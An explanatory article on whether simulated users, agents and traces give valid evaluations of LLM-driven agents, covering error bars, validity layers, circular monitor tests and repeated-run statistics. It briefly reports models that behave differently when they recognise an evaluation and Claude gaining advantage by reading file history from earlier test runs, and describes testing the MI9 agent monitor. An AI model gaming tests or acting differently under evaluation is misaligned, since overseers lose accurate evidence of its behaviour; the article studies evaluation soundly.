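# Validity of simulated agent populations for evaluating LLM-driven agents

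## What a simulated agent population is

A simulated agent population is a set of artificial users, agents or tasks that stands in for the real ones. Developers use them to test LLM-driven agents, in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, calls software tools and works towards a goal over several steps. For example, a booking agent might read a customer's request, search for flights, ask about dates and change a record in an airline's database. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car on different roads.

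Such a test is made up of tasks, each a single problem with fixed inputs and a criterion of success. A run is one attempt at a task, and a grader (a piece of code, another model or a person) decides whether it succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome it produces. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

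### Why developers simulate, and how

A real trial, in which the agent meets actual people, systems or traffic, gives the most direct evidence about an agent, but it is slow, costly or risky. An A/B test, which shows different versions of a product to different groups of users, takes days or weeks to give a clear result and covers only changes the company has already deployed. Monitoring a live system reveals faults after they have reached users. Studies with trained raters are expensive, and in law, finance or medicine the raters have to be experts. Anthropic contrasts these drawbacks with the advantages of automated tests, which can put an agent through thousands of tasks without affecting customers. It also warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match real usage.

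Suppose a shop wants to know how often its new agent will handle refund requests correctly. It first defines the quantity it wants to estimate, say the share of next month's requests that end in the right decision. It then samples parameter configurations, each a set of numbers or traits that define one simulated customer, such as patience for four messages, a £60 order and a typing error in every twentieth word. The shop has to choose the distribution of these configurations, and may take it from sales records or guess. A program or a language model then generates each customer's behaviour from its configuration. A grader scores every conversation, and the average score is the estimate.

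Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, formalise a parallel case, in which a model answers survey questions in place of people. Their notation also fits the shop. P is the distribution of real customers, and F(z) is the probability that the agent succeeds with customer z. The shop wants to know μ, the average of F(z) over P. The simulation instead estimates μ_sim, the average of F_sim(z) over P_sim, where F_sim and P_sim are the simulated counterparts of F and P. The two averages can differ because the mix of customers is wrong, or because a correctly described customer behaves wrongly in the simulation. Good sales records can correct the mix but not the behaviour.

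### What the simulation replaces

Simulations differ in how much of the real situation they remove, and a reader of a result needs to know which parts were real.

The most drastic substitution replaces the agent's own outputs. A researcher writes a program that draws "success" or "failure" from an assumed probability, and no language model runs. The program can calculate what would happen to a ten-step job if the agent failed at 5% of steps, but it cannot provide evidence that any agent fails at that rate, because the researcher assumed the rate.

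More often the agent is real and the simulation replaces the people or other agents it interacts with. A user simulator is a language model instructed to play a customer with a goal, some personal details and perhaps a short temper. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way.

A simulation can also replace **the environment and tools** with a copy of a website, a mock database or a model that predicts what a tool would return. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, treats simulated users and surroundings together because in both cases the simulator may not be a faithful proxy for what it replaces.

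An evaluation can combine these substitutions. τ-bench replaces the customer and the company's database but keeps the agent. SWE-bench has agents repair bugs in existing software projects, so it needs no customer, and it grades the repairs by running each project's own tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can tell an evaluation from deployment and act differently, so keeping the real model does not guarantee its real behaviour.

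### Sampling error, and the error that sampling cannot touch

A run that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails is a Bernoulli draw, like the toss of a weighted coin. If n runs share the same p and are independent, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k successes is then C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. Independence means that, once p is known, learning the result of one run does not change the probability that another succeeds.

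The observed success rate will differ from p by chance, typically by about one standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and gives the usual 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 100 runs with 70 successes, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the interval is 70% plus or minus 9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so it falls to 4.5 points with 400 runs and 0.9 with 10,000.

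*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, an agent that succeeds in 20 runs out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, which implies that it is certain to succeed every time. Anthropic nevertheless advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent have effects large enough to see. That is reasonable for catching gross faults but not for supporting a claim about a success rate, because at 20 runs and 70% success the margin is about 20 points even if one trusts the formula. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars, describes evaluation results as still largely lacking them in July 2026.

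Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when the grouping was taken into account. Agent runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill, such as a test machine running short of memory. Anthropic also found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the file history left by earlier runs.

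All of this concerns the distance between the observed rate and μ_sim. The shop cares about μ, and the total error splits into two parts:

estimate − μ = (estimate − μ_sim) + (μ_sim − μ)

More draws shrink the first bracket towards zero but leave the second unchanged, because it does not contain n. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a true rate of 40% and a simulation whose own average is 60%. By the ordinary formula, ten draws that happen to average 60% give an interval from about 30% to 90%, which is wide but contains the true rate. A hundred draws give 50% to 70%, and 10,000 give 59% to 61%, both of which exclude the true rate.

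Huang and colleagues ask how many simulated answers one can use before the resulting confidence interval becomes misleading. They take questions that people have already answered, widen the intervals by a fixed safety factor, and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still cover the human averages about as often as they should. That number, corrected for the safety factor, is the model's effective human sample size. On 385 questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 respondents, the best result among eight models. On 412 school mathematics questions, every model was equivalent to about 20 pupils or fewer. The newest of the eight models is GPT-5 mini, from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models. The method can be applied to any model, but it needs human answers to similar questions, because nobody can work out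 how far to trust a simulation from the simulation alone.

### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its conclusion is about. An audit by Zhu and colleagues, cited in Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Leaving the database unchanged was evidently enough to pass some tasks, so scores on the airline tasks do not measure only skill at handling bookings.

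External validity concerns whether a result from the simulation holds in the real setting. Even if the tasks are sound and the agent does well on them, real customers may be vaguer or less patient than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated with human users on τ-bench and concludes that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

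A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same answer. When a model samples its answers at random, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models, according to *evalci*. Even a reliable test can be a bad one. Caban imagines a grader that checks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by searching for the word "Paris". It would always mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct.

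Caban arranges these problems in three layers, one for each stage of an agent evaluation:

V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3

V1 measures how closely the generated tasks match the tasks the test is meant to cover. V2 measures how closely success rates with simulated users match those with real users. V3 measures how well the grader agrees with an independent standard, usually human raters. Each runs from 0 to 1. If V1 is 0.7, V2 is 0.8 and V3 is 0.75, the test's overall validity is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.42.

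Caban presents the inequality as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it is hard to see how it could become one. V1 is defined through a distance between two distributions, while V2 and V3 are coefficients of agreement, so their product has no obvious unit. Errors can also cancel, since a customer who is too easy and a grader who is too strict may together produce roughly the right success rate. The numerical evidence is also limited. Caban could not estimate V3 for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups, mostly because their graders are fixed rules and there is no second rater to compare them with. The V1 of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the do-nothing result, which concerned the airline tasks.

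The division into layers is more useful than the multiplication because each layer needs its own evidence. Experts have to inspect the tasks, real users have to attempt a matched set of them, and people have to check the grader's verdicts. Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation suggests that papers rarely document this last check, since 26 of them had no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers by hand to cover known problems, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

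### An older problem

Social scientists met the same difficulty decades before language models. In agent-based modelling, which dates from Thomas Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods in the early 1970s, researchers give many artificial individuals simple rules and observe the pattern that emerges. In Schelling's model, segregation arises from individuals' preferences about their neighbours. The pattern matches real cities, but a model of discriminatory lending would match them too, so the match doesn't favour either explanation. Naylor and Finger had already called unvalidated simulation models "void of meaning" in 1967, and proposed that modellers state their assumptions, test them against data where possible, then compare the model's inputs and outputs with those of the real system.

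Modellers later settled on a more modest standard, operational validity, which requires only that a model be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Even this standard proved hard to meet. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe a field in which every model was tailor-made, hardly any could be replicated, and some findings turned out to result from software bugs. Using a language model makes the simulated individuals more lifelike but the simulation harder to check, because an older model's rules can be read in its code, whereas those of an LLM-driven agent lie in what *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls "opaque, uninspectable" model weights.

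Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several LLM-driven agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. About half included some objective check against outside evidence, an improvement on the older habit of arguing from plausibility. But 22 relied mainly on subjective judgement, and 15 of those used nothing else. In the weakest cases, a language model judged whether a language model's output was believable. Comparison with well-known social patterns is also flawed, because the model was probably trained on the research that describes those patterns and may be repeating it.

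Most of the studies also relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg connect this with cost, and estimate that 1,000 runs of a modest simulation would have cost $5,000 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. That is $5 per run, so cost hardly explains why most studies didn't do two runs, or ten. One person did all the coding for the review. The review excluded studies mainly about completing tasks, so its counts describe simulated societies and can't be used as failure rates for tests of working agents. Researchers who test agents with simulated customers still have to show that those customers behave like people.

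Research has since grown much faster than agreement on how to validate it. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, still found no consensus on validation. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 studies, most of which compare the average behaviour of simulated and real people. Fewer compare the spread of behaviour, and those that do usually find that simulated people are more alike than real ones. A shop that tests its agent on simulated customers may therefore never test it on one who shouts, lies or gives up after one message, even if the simulated customers are accurate on average.

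## Random draws in place of model runs

In a parametric simulation of agents, a random-number generator produces the successes and failures using parameters the researcher chose, and no agent is run. The output still looks like the log of a real evaluation, with thousands of rows and a success rate for each group.

### From assigned rates to findings

The researcher first gives each member of the population its traits. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which studies human-robot teams and not LLM-driven agents, draws each person's expertise from a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and task difficulty from another normal distribution. A rule then combines expertise and difficulty into a probability of success, and a Bernoulli draw decides whether each attempt succeeds. The researcher averages the draws by group and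 tests whether the groups differ.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether simulated users accurately measure how agents perform on hard tasks, but has no money to recruit people and so generates both the simulated and the "human" users. The researcher gives agents A, B and C success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% with simulated users. The researcher suspects that real people are harder to serve, and subtracts 15 percentage points from every agent for users labelled "human". In the last column, the penalty varies between agents instead.

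| Agent | Simulated users | "Human" users, equal penalty | "Human" users, unequal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| C | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Average | 40% | 25% | 25% |

With enough draws under the equal penalty, the program returns averages close to 40% and 25%. The researcher can then report that simulated users overestimate success on hard tasks by 15 points, but that gap is the number the researcher typed in, plus a little noise. If the researcher had added 15 points instead of subtracting them, the same program would have shown an underestimate.

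A p-value can make this look like a discovery. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. For two groups of n draws each, with success probabilities p1 and p2, the typical difference measured in standard errors is

z = (p1 − p2) × √n / √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))

and p falls below 0.001 once z passes 3.29. For 40% against 25%, 25 draws in each group typically give a p of about 0.25, and 100 draws give about 0.02. A little over 200 draws bring it below 0.001, although the researcher has learned nothing more about users in the meantime. Even a difference of one point, 40% against 39%, gets there with about 52,000 draws in each group, which a laptop can produce in under a second.

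Ecologists have had this problem with their own models. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that modellers can choose their p-value by choosing the number of runs. The test also checks whether two groups are identical when the modeller has programmed them to differ. In one of their examples, the developers of a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs tested whether the form of the lobsters' feeding behaviour mattered. With nearly 24,000 degrees of freedom, they got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, but they disregarded the test, compared the results by eye and concluded that the form of the behaviour had little effect.

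White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference instead. That helps when the size emerges from many interacting rules, as in the reef example, but not when the researcher assigned it directly. Their objection to testing a hypothesis already known to be false doesn't apply to runs of a real model, because the researcher didn't set the model's success rate.

The equal penalty also preserves the agents' ranking, because the researcher put A ahead of B and B ahead of C, then subtracted the same amount from each. With 1,000 draws per agent, the chance that A and B swap places by luck is less than one in 100,000. The last column shows what could happen if A relies on asking users to clarify their requests and people often ignore those questions. A loses 35 points, while B and C lose five each. The average gap is still 15 points, but A drops from first place to last. Rankings therefore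 carry over from simulated users to people only if the penalty is similar for every agent, and subtracting the same amount from all of them assumes this in advance.

### A manuscript with 85,050 interactions

*Measuring the Validity Gap*, an anonymous and undated manuscript, reports results of this kind. It examines whether agents' results with LLM-simulated users predict their results with real users. The abstract reports 85,050 interactions, 24,300 "human" and 60,750 simulated, but the method section describes the 24,300 as interactions "with simulated human users".

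The manuscript doesn't mention recruiting participants. It names no language model or task, and refers to its six agents only as A to F. It doesn't explain how either set of outcomes was produced, so a reader cannot tell whether any model ran or someone assigned the rates. The design crosses the six agents with three levels of difficulty, three countries and three age groups, which makes 162 combinations. The totals work out to exactly 150 "human" and 375 simulated interactions per combination.

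The agents succeeded with 73.0% of "human" users and 68.2% of simulated ones on easy tasks, 46.9% and 52.8% on medium tasks, and 19.9% and 39.2% on hard tasks. The average absolute gap is 10 percentage points. All three differences have p-values below 0.001, but with this many interactions almost any difference would. If the interactions are spread evenly, each gap has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so even the smallest is eight standard errors from zero.

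If the "human" users were simulated, these gaps measure how much one simulation differs from another. The manuscript is presented as an extension of *Lost in Simulation* (2026), in which Seshadri and colleagues used real participants and found a gap of the opposite sign on the hardest tasks.

The other headline result is perfect agreement between the two rankings of the agents, measured by Kendall's τ. This statistic is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six agents make 15 pairs, and all 15 agreed, so τ is 1.0. Six agents can be ranked in 720 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exact reverses. Together these chances are 2 in 720, or 0.0028, which the manuscript reports as a p-value of 0.003. This calculation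 doesn't use the number of interactions, so the p-value would have been the same with 85 interactions or 85 million.

It also tests the implausible alternative that the two rankings are unrelated. The design gave the agents "varying capability levels". If the same levels fed both sets of outcomes, the rankings would agree unless the draws were very unlucky. The manuscript also reports that the agreement held across 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are new samples drawn from the same interactions. Resampling can show that the ranking isn't a fluke of the draws, but not that real people would produce the same ranking.

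The manuscript also reports that a classifier could tell "human" from simulated interactions with 93.1% accuracy, mainly by how often users retried. Answering "simulated" every time would score 71.4%, the simulated share of the data. The result shows that the two sets differ, which could be true even if people produced neither of them.

The manuscript's practical advice could mislead readers. It recommends correcting simulated success rates by difficulty, and on hard tasks its figures would cut a developer's estimate roughly in half. It also recommends using simulated users to compare agents. These data support neither recommendation unless real people took part, and the method section indicates that they didn't.

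### When real models follow the draws

Some researchers publish a parametric simulation and then run actual models, so readers can see how much the assumed numbers mattered. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) presents a system that decides which agent in a team should handle a task. It keeps a separate record of each agent's success on each type of task and marks down agents with few recorded attempts. In the simulation, agent A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and agent B has the reverse rates. A simpler router with a single score per agent sent every hard task to the wrong agent, while Qiao's system did so 0.7% of the time. A note under the results describes the simpler router's 100% failure rate as "by design".

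The simulation does run the router, so it tests whether the routing code works. But it assumes how much the agents differ, which determines how much a good router can gain. Qiao then tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easy problems and Claude solved 89.5%. On the hard problems, GPT-4o solved 38.0% and Claude solved 56.5%. The real models differed by 1.7 points on the easy problems and 18.5 on the hard ones, while the simulated agents had differed by 65 points on both types of task.

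With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, always choosing the better simulated agent for each type raises success from 57.5% to 90%. With the real pair of models and Qiao's mix of 112 easy and 88 hard problems, Claude alone solves 75.0%, and always choosing the better model for each type raises this to 75.9%. The assumed reversal does appear in the real models, but using it to choose between them adds less than one percentage point on this test.

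Qiao also added noise to the simulation, moving each task's success probability up or down by as much as 20 points, and concluded that the system's advantage was not an artefact of the design. The test could hardly have failed, because the noise amounts to a slightly lower success rate. A 90% probability that moves at random by up to 20 points, capped at 100%, averages 88.75%, and a single success-or-failure draw made this way is indistinguishable from a plain draw at 88.75%.

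Results on established benchmarks are better evidence for Qiao's system. It resolved 31.4% of 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, against 22.3% for the router with one score per agent. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it scored 44.2% against 38.1%, but the reported GAIA figures cannot all be right. Qiao lists 54 tasks at the lowest level, 25 at the middle and 86 at the highest. Given the reported accuracy at the lowest and highest levels, an overall score of 44.2% would require about 31 successes on the 25 middle-level tasks.

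*From Bits to Boardrooms* (2025), which proposes a way for LLM-driven agents to share out business tasks, compares its simulation with reality more loosely. Its robustness test gives five agents preset trust scores from 0.85 down to 0.25, lets the scores drift by normally distributed amounts, and adds a 15% chance of a hard failure or long delay. The paper then argues for external validity because real outputs showed timeouts in 2.3% of cases and the wrong language in 3.1%. It describes these rates as close to its synthetic ones, though both are far below 15%. It also matches a simulated improvement of about 13% with a 25% rise in a text-quality score, from 18.7 to 23.4. These two results agree only in direction, as they would for any scheduler that helped at all.

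### Traces written for the monitor

A language model can also write the record of an agent's behaviour. The text is more detailed than a column of successes and failures, but no agent took the steps it describes. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system, developed at the bank Barclays, that follows an agent's steps and intervenes when they break a rule. For example, it can flag a bank transfer that no manager approves within 60 seconds.

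To test MI9, Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the governance logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the results under separate instructions. They report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing logging tools with a rule checker.

The evaluation is circular because of how the traces were made. The generator wrote them in MI9's own event format and gave each one the violation its scenario called for. The format includes "cognitive events", such as an agent revising its goal or consulting its memory, which the competing tools did not receive. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakest competitor's score to most violations originating in such events, but the generator chose where each violation originated. Real agents may not expose these events,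 and the paper acknowledges that MI9 would then have blind spots.

The mix of scenarios is also a poor match for the system's stated purpose. Privilege escalation, in which an agent acquires permissions it should not have, is one of the four risks MI9 is meant to control, but only 9 scenarios involve it, while 148 involve model inversion, an attempt to extract private information from a model. The false-positive rate also needs careful interpretation, because the paper divides false alarms by all detections claimed. The usual definition divides them by the number of harmless cases, of which there were 362. Operators need that rate to know how often the system will interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong.

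Wang and colleagues reasonably chose written traces because dangerous behaviour is rare in real logs, and a monitor might wait a long time for its first example of some failures. Written traces also let anyone repeat the test. They released their prompts and scripts, and they call for validation in live systems. The scenarios are useful as a basic check, since a monitor that misses a violation written in its own format has an obvious fault. But a detection rate of 99.81% on such traces gives no basis for predicting the rate on a bank's working agents.

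Physicists who reconstruct hidden objects from scattered waves call a similar fault the "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines it as using the same, or nearly the same, theory to create artificial data and to interpret them. The usual advice is to keep the two steps unconnected, although Wirgin questions whether anyone can define "no connection" precisely. MI9's judge never saw the hidden answers, which removes one connection, but the event format and the family of models are still shared.

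Circular tests are tempting because the people who propose a method usually choose the artificial data for testing it. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) describes this conflict of interest in statistics. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) showed how misleading the results can be in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a prediction method with no expected advantage, registered a simulation study of it in advance, and then used questionable research practices to make it appear better than established competitors.

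### Where assigned numbers belong

Statisticians nevertheless have good reason to rely on invented data. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed 100 articles from a medical statistics journal. Of the 97 that drew data from an assumed distribution, 69 based none of their parameters on real data. The lack of real data matters less here than it would for agents, because the statistical method being tested actually runs on the artificial data. Researchers use such data because they know the true answer in advance and can check whether the method recovers it.

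Assigned numbers can check code and algebra in the same way. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain of agents that pass work to one another. Each agent introduces a new error with probability g, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. If m is the share of faulty work at one step, the share at the next step is

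g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) × m

The share of faulty work eventually settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ), where g is the rate at which agents introduce errors and ρ is the share of inherited errors that checks catch. If agents introduce errors 5% of the time and checks catch half of the inherited ones, about 9.5% of the work ends up faulty. Without checks, all of it eventually becomes faulty. Anand and Singh simulated 72 combinations of g and ρ, with 200,000 pieces of work in each, and no result differed from the formula by more than 0.0029. They state that this comparison can expose a mistake in the code or the algebra but does not validate the model as a description of LLM behaviour. The main experiments made no calls to a language model, and the simulation assumes that agents err independently, which may not hold for agents built on the same LLM.

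Random draws can also show which assumption a conclusion depends on, a use known as sensitivity analysis. Anand and Singh derived a rule for when to stop relying on an automated check that may have broken down. Their derivation assumed that agents introduce new errors equally often whether or not the check is working. In 100 random parameter configurations that met this condition, the best policy always had the predicted form. When they dropped the condition, the best policy lacked that form in 9 of 500 configurations. A single counterexample refutes a general rule, even if its configuration is unrealistic. The 9 in 500 does not estimate how often real systems break the rule, because the count depends on the range of parameters sampled.

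The same approach would improve the study of agents A, B and C. Varying the common penalty from 5 to 25 points would leave A in front every time and make the ranking look robust. Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together where possible, because changing them one at a time can hide interactions. If the penalty for working with real people can differ between agents, B overtakes A once A's penalty is over 10 points larger than B's. The simulation cannot show whether the penalties differ that much, but it does show that a trial with real people should measure the difference.

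Simulation can help to plan the size of that trial too. Suppose a shop wants to detect a rise in its agent's success rate from 70% to 75%. By the standard formula, it needs about 1,250 independent conversations with each version for an 80% chance of a p-value below the usual 0.05. If no simple formula fits, for example because the same customers return several times, the shop can simulate the trial at different sizes and count how often it detects the difference. The shop can assume the rise for this purpose, because it is only estimating the chance that the trial would detect such a rise if it were real.

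Researchers can also measure a model's success rates before drawing from them. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) trains a program to choose how a language model should break up a problem, but training takes more attempts than it is practical to pay for. The researchers therefore prompted the real model repeatedly at each level of task complexity and used the share of valid answers as its simulated success rate. The draws give some evidence of how the model performs on that kind of task, but they assume that every attempt at a given complexity succeeds independently and with the same probability.

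## Treating repeated runs as coin flips

Running an agent is expensive, so developers often run it a few times and calculate the results of further runs. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs, treating each run as a fair coin toss implies that two runs of a task will both succeed a quarter of the time. This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard.

Two measures describe repeated runs of the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A programmer who can try five repairs and keep one that passes the project's tests cares about pass@k. A shop whose agent must handle the same refund request correctly every time cares about pass^k. For a single task with success probability p and independent runs,

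pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) both give a formula for pass^k that is correct for one task. But a test's score is an average over many tasks, and raising that average to the power k gives a different answer from raising each task's success rate to the power k and then averaging.

An agent that solves every task half of the time will succeed twice in a row on 25% of tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others will succeed twice in a row on 50%. Both have an average success rate of 50%. In general,

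pass^2 = μ² + σ²

where μ is the average success probability and σ² is its variance across tasks. The coin-flip calculation leaves out σ², so it underestimates pass^k. It also overestimates pass@k: five coin flips include at least one success 97% of the time, but retries add nothing for an agent that always or never solves each task.

### The beta-binomial model

To model how success probabilities vary across tasks, a researcher needs a distribution. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). If both parameters are 1, all success probabilities are equally likely. If both are well above 1, most tasks have similar probabilities, and if both are below 1, the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. In the beta-binomial model, each task's success probability is drawn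 from this distribution, and each run of the task is a coin flip with that probability of success.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ² / (μ(1 − μ))

The intraclass correlation between runs of the same task is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if the agent solves each task either every time or never. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, it equals 1/(α + β + 1).

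Take α = β = 0.2. The average success rate is 0.2/0.4, or 50%, and ρ is 1/1.4, or 0.71. The probability of two successes is

(0.2/0.4) × (1.2/1.4) = 0.43

The factor 1.2/1.4, about 86%, is the probability that a second run succeeds if the first one did. It is higher than 50% because a success suggests that the task is easy for the agent. The runs are independent given the task's own success probability, but not given only the average. The probability of five successes in a row is 35%, compared with 3% for a fair coin.

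### What happens when models repeat a task

Real success rates can be this polarised. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. The median ρ was 0.744 with the more detailed prompt, and the fitted values of α and β were all between 0.01 and 0.56. On average, models solved a problem either all five times or never in 80% of cases.

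GPT-4.1, for example, succeeded in 59.6% of its runs. The coin-flip calculation implies that it would solve 7.5% of the problems in all five runs, but it solved 47.5% of them. The fitted beta distribution gives about 50%. The beta model was less useful for predicting results on new problems. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to half of the problems and used it to predict the share of the other half that a model would solve all five times. Its predictions missed by 7.9 percentage points on average, while reusing the share observed in the first half missed by 7.7.

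These models each wrote a single program and did not work as agents. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes a model pick its words less randomly and so makes runs more alike. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ for agents, mostly with 64 runs per question. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and a ρ of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63.

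Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of reliability and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ rises too. This is poor advice, because an agent that solves every task 95% of the time has a ρ of 0, and one that always fails the same half of its tasks can have a ρ of 1. The correlation is useful for planning a test but not for ranking agents.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's overall score changes when the same test is repeated. They tested three models on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, using two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. A combination's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

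Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose its most likely next word, but the scores still varied. In one repair to the web framework Django, two such runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The runs then used different commands, and only one run fixed the problem.

The table compares coin-flip predictions with the results of two of these combinations, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold and Devstral-2 on nano-agent.

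| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| All five runs succeed: coin flips | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| All five runs succeed: observed | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| At least one of five succeeds: coin flips | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| At least one of five succeeds: observed | 52.9% | 76.2% |

A beta distribution fitted to DeepSWE-preview's average and the observed 15.5% comes much closer. Its ρ is 0.56, and it predicts that at least one of five runs will succeed on 56% of tasks.

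Despite the gaps of up to six points, the agents' scores vary less between runs than they would if every task were a coin flip with the same odds. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, DeepSWE-preview's scores on 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, but the actual figure was 1.5. For Devstral-2, the corresponding figures are 2.2 and 1.1. Tasks that an agent always or never solves add nothing to the differences between runs.

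Newer models show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, and a coin with that bias would land heads 20 times in a row about once in 50,000 attempts. Astra's estimated pass^20 was 46.9%, the second highest among the tested models, although it ranked fifth by average success. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

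### More tasks or more runs

The correlation also determines how much a repeated run adds to the precision of a score. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks n times each. One run has variance v = μ(1 − μ), and two runs of the same task have covariance ρv. The average of a task's n runs therefore has variance

(1/n²) × [nv + n(n − 1)ρv] = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides this by N:

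variance of the score = v/(Nn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The coin-flip formula gives the variance as v/(Nn), which is too small by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The next table shows the effect for 500 runs with an average success rate of 50% and a ρ of 0.74. The coin-flip formula gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points in every row.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Variance factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
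| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.96 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 25 | 18.76 | 9.7 points |

For a fixed total number of runs, then, it is best to use as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give the same advice, but they recommend the coin-flip standard error. For their 50 FRAMES questions with 64 runs each, that standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points at 70% accuracy, whereas the correct figure is about 5 points if ρ is 0.6.

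Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeated runs can improve a score's precision. Their "variance ceiling" is the variance of a score from one run per problem, divided by the variance that would remain after infinitely many runs. This ratio equals 1/ρ, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, with a median of 1.34. Because the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. At a ρ of 0.744, running the 99 problems infinitely many times gives about the same precision as running 133 problems once.

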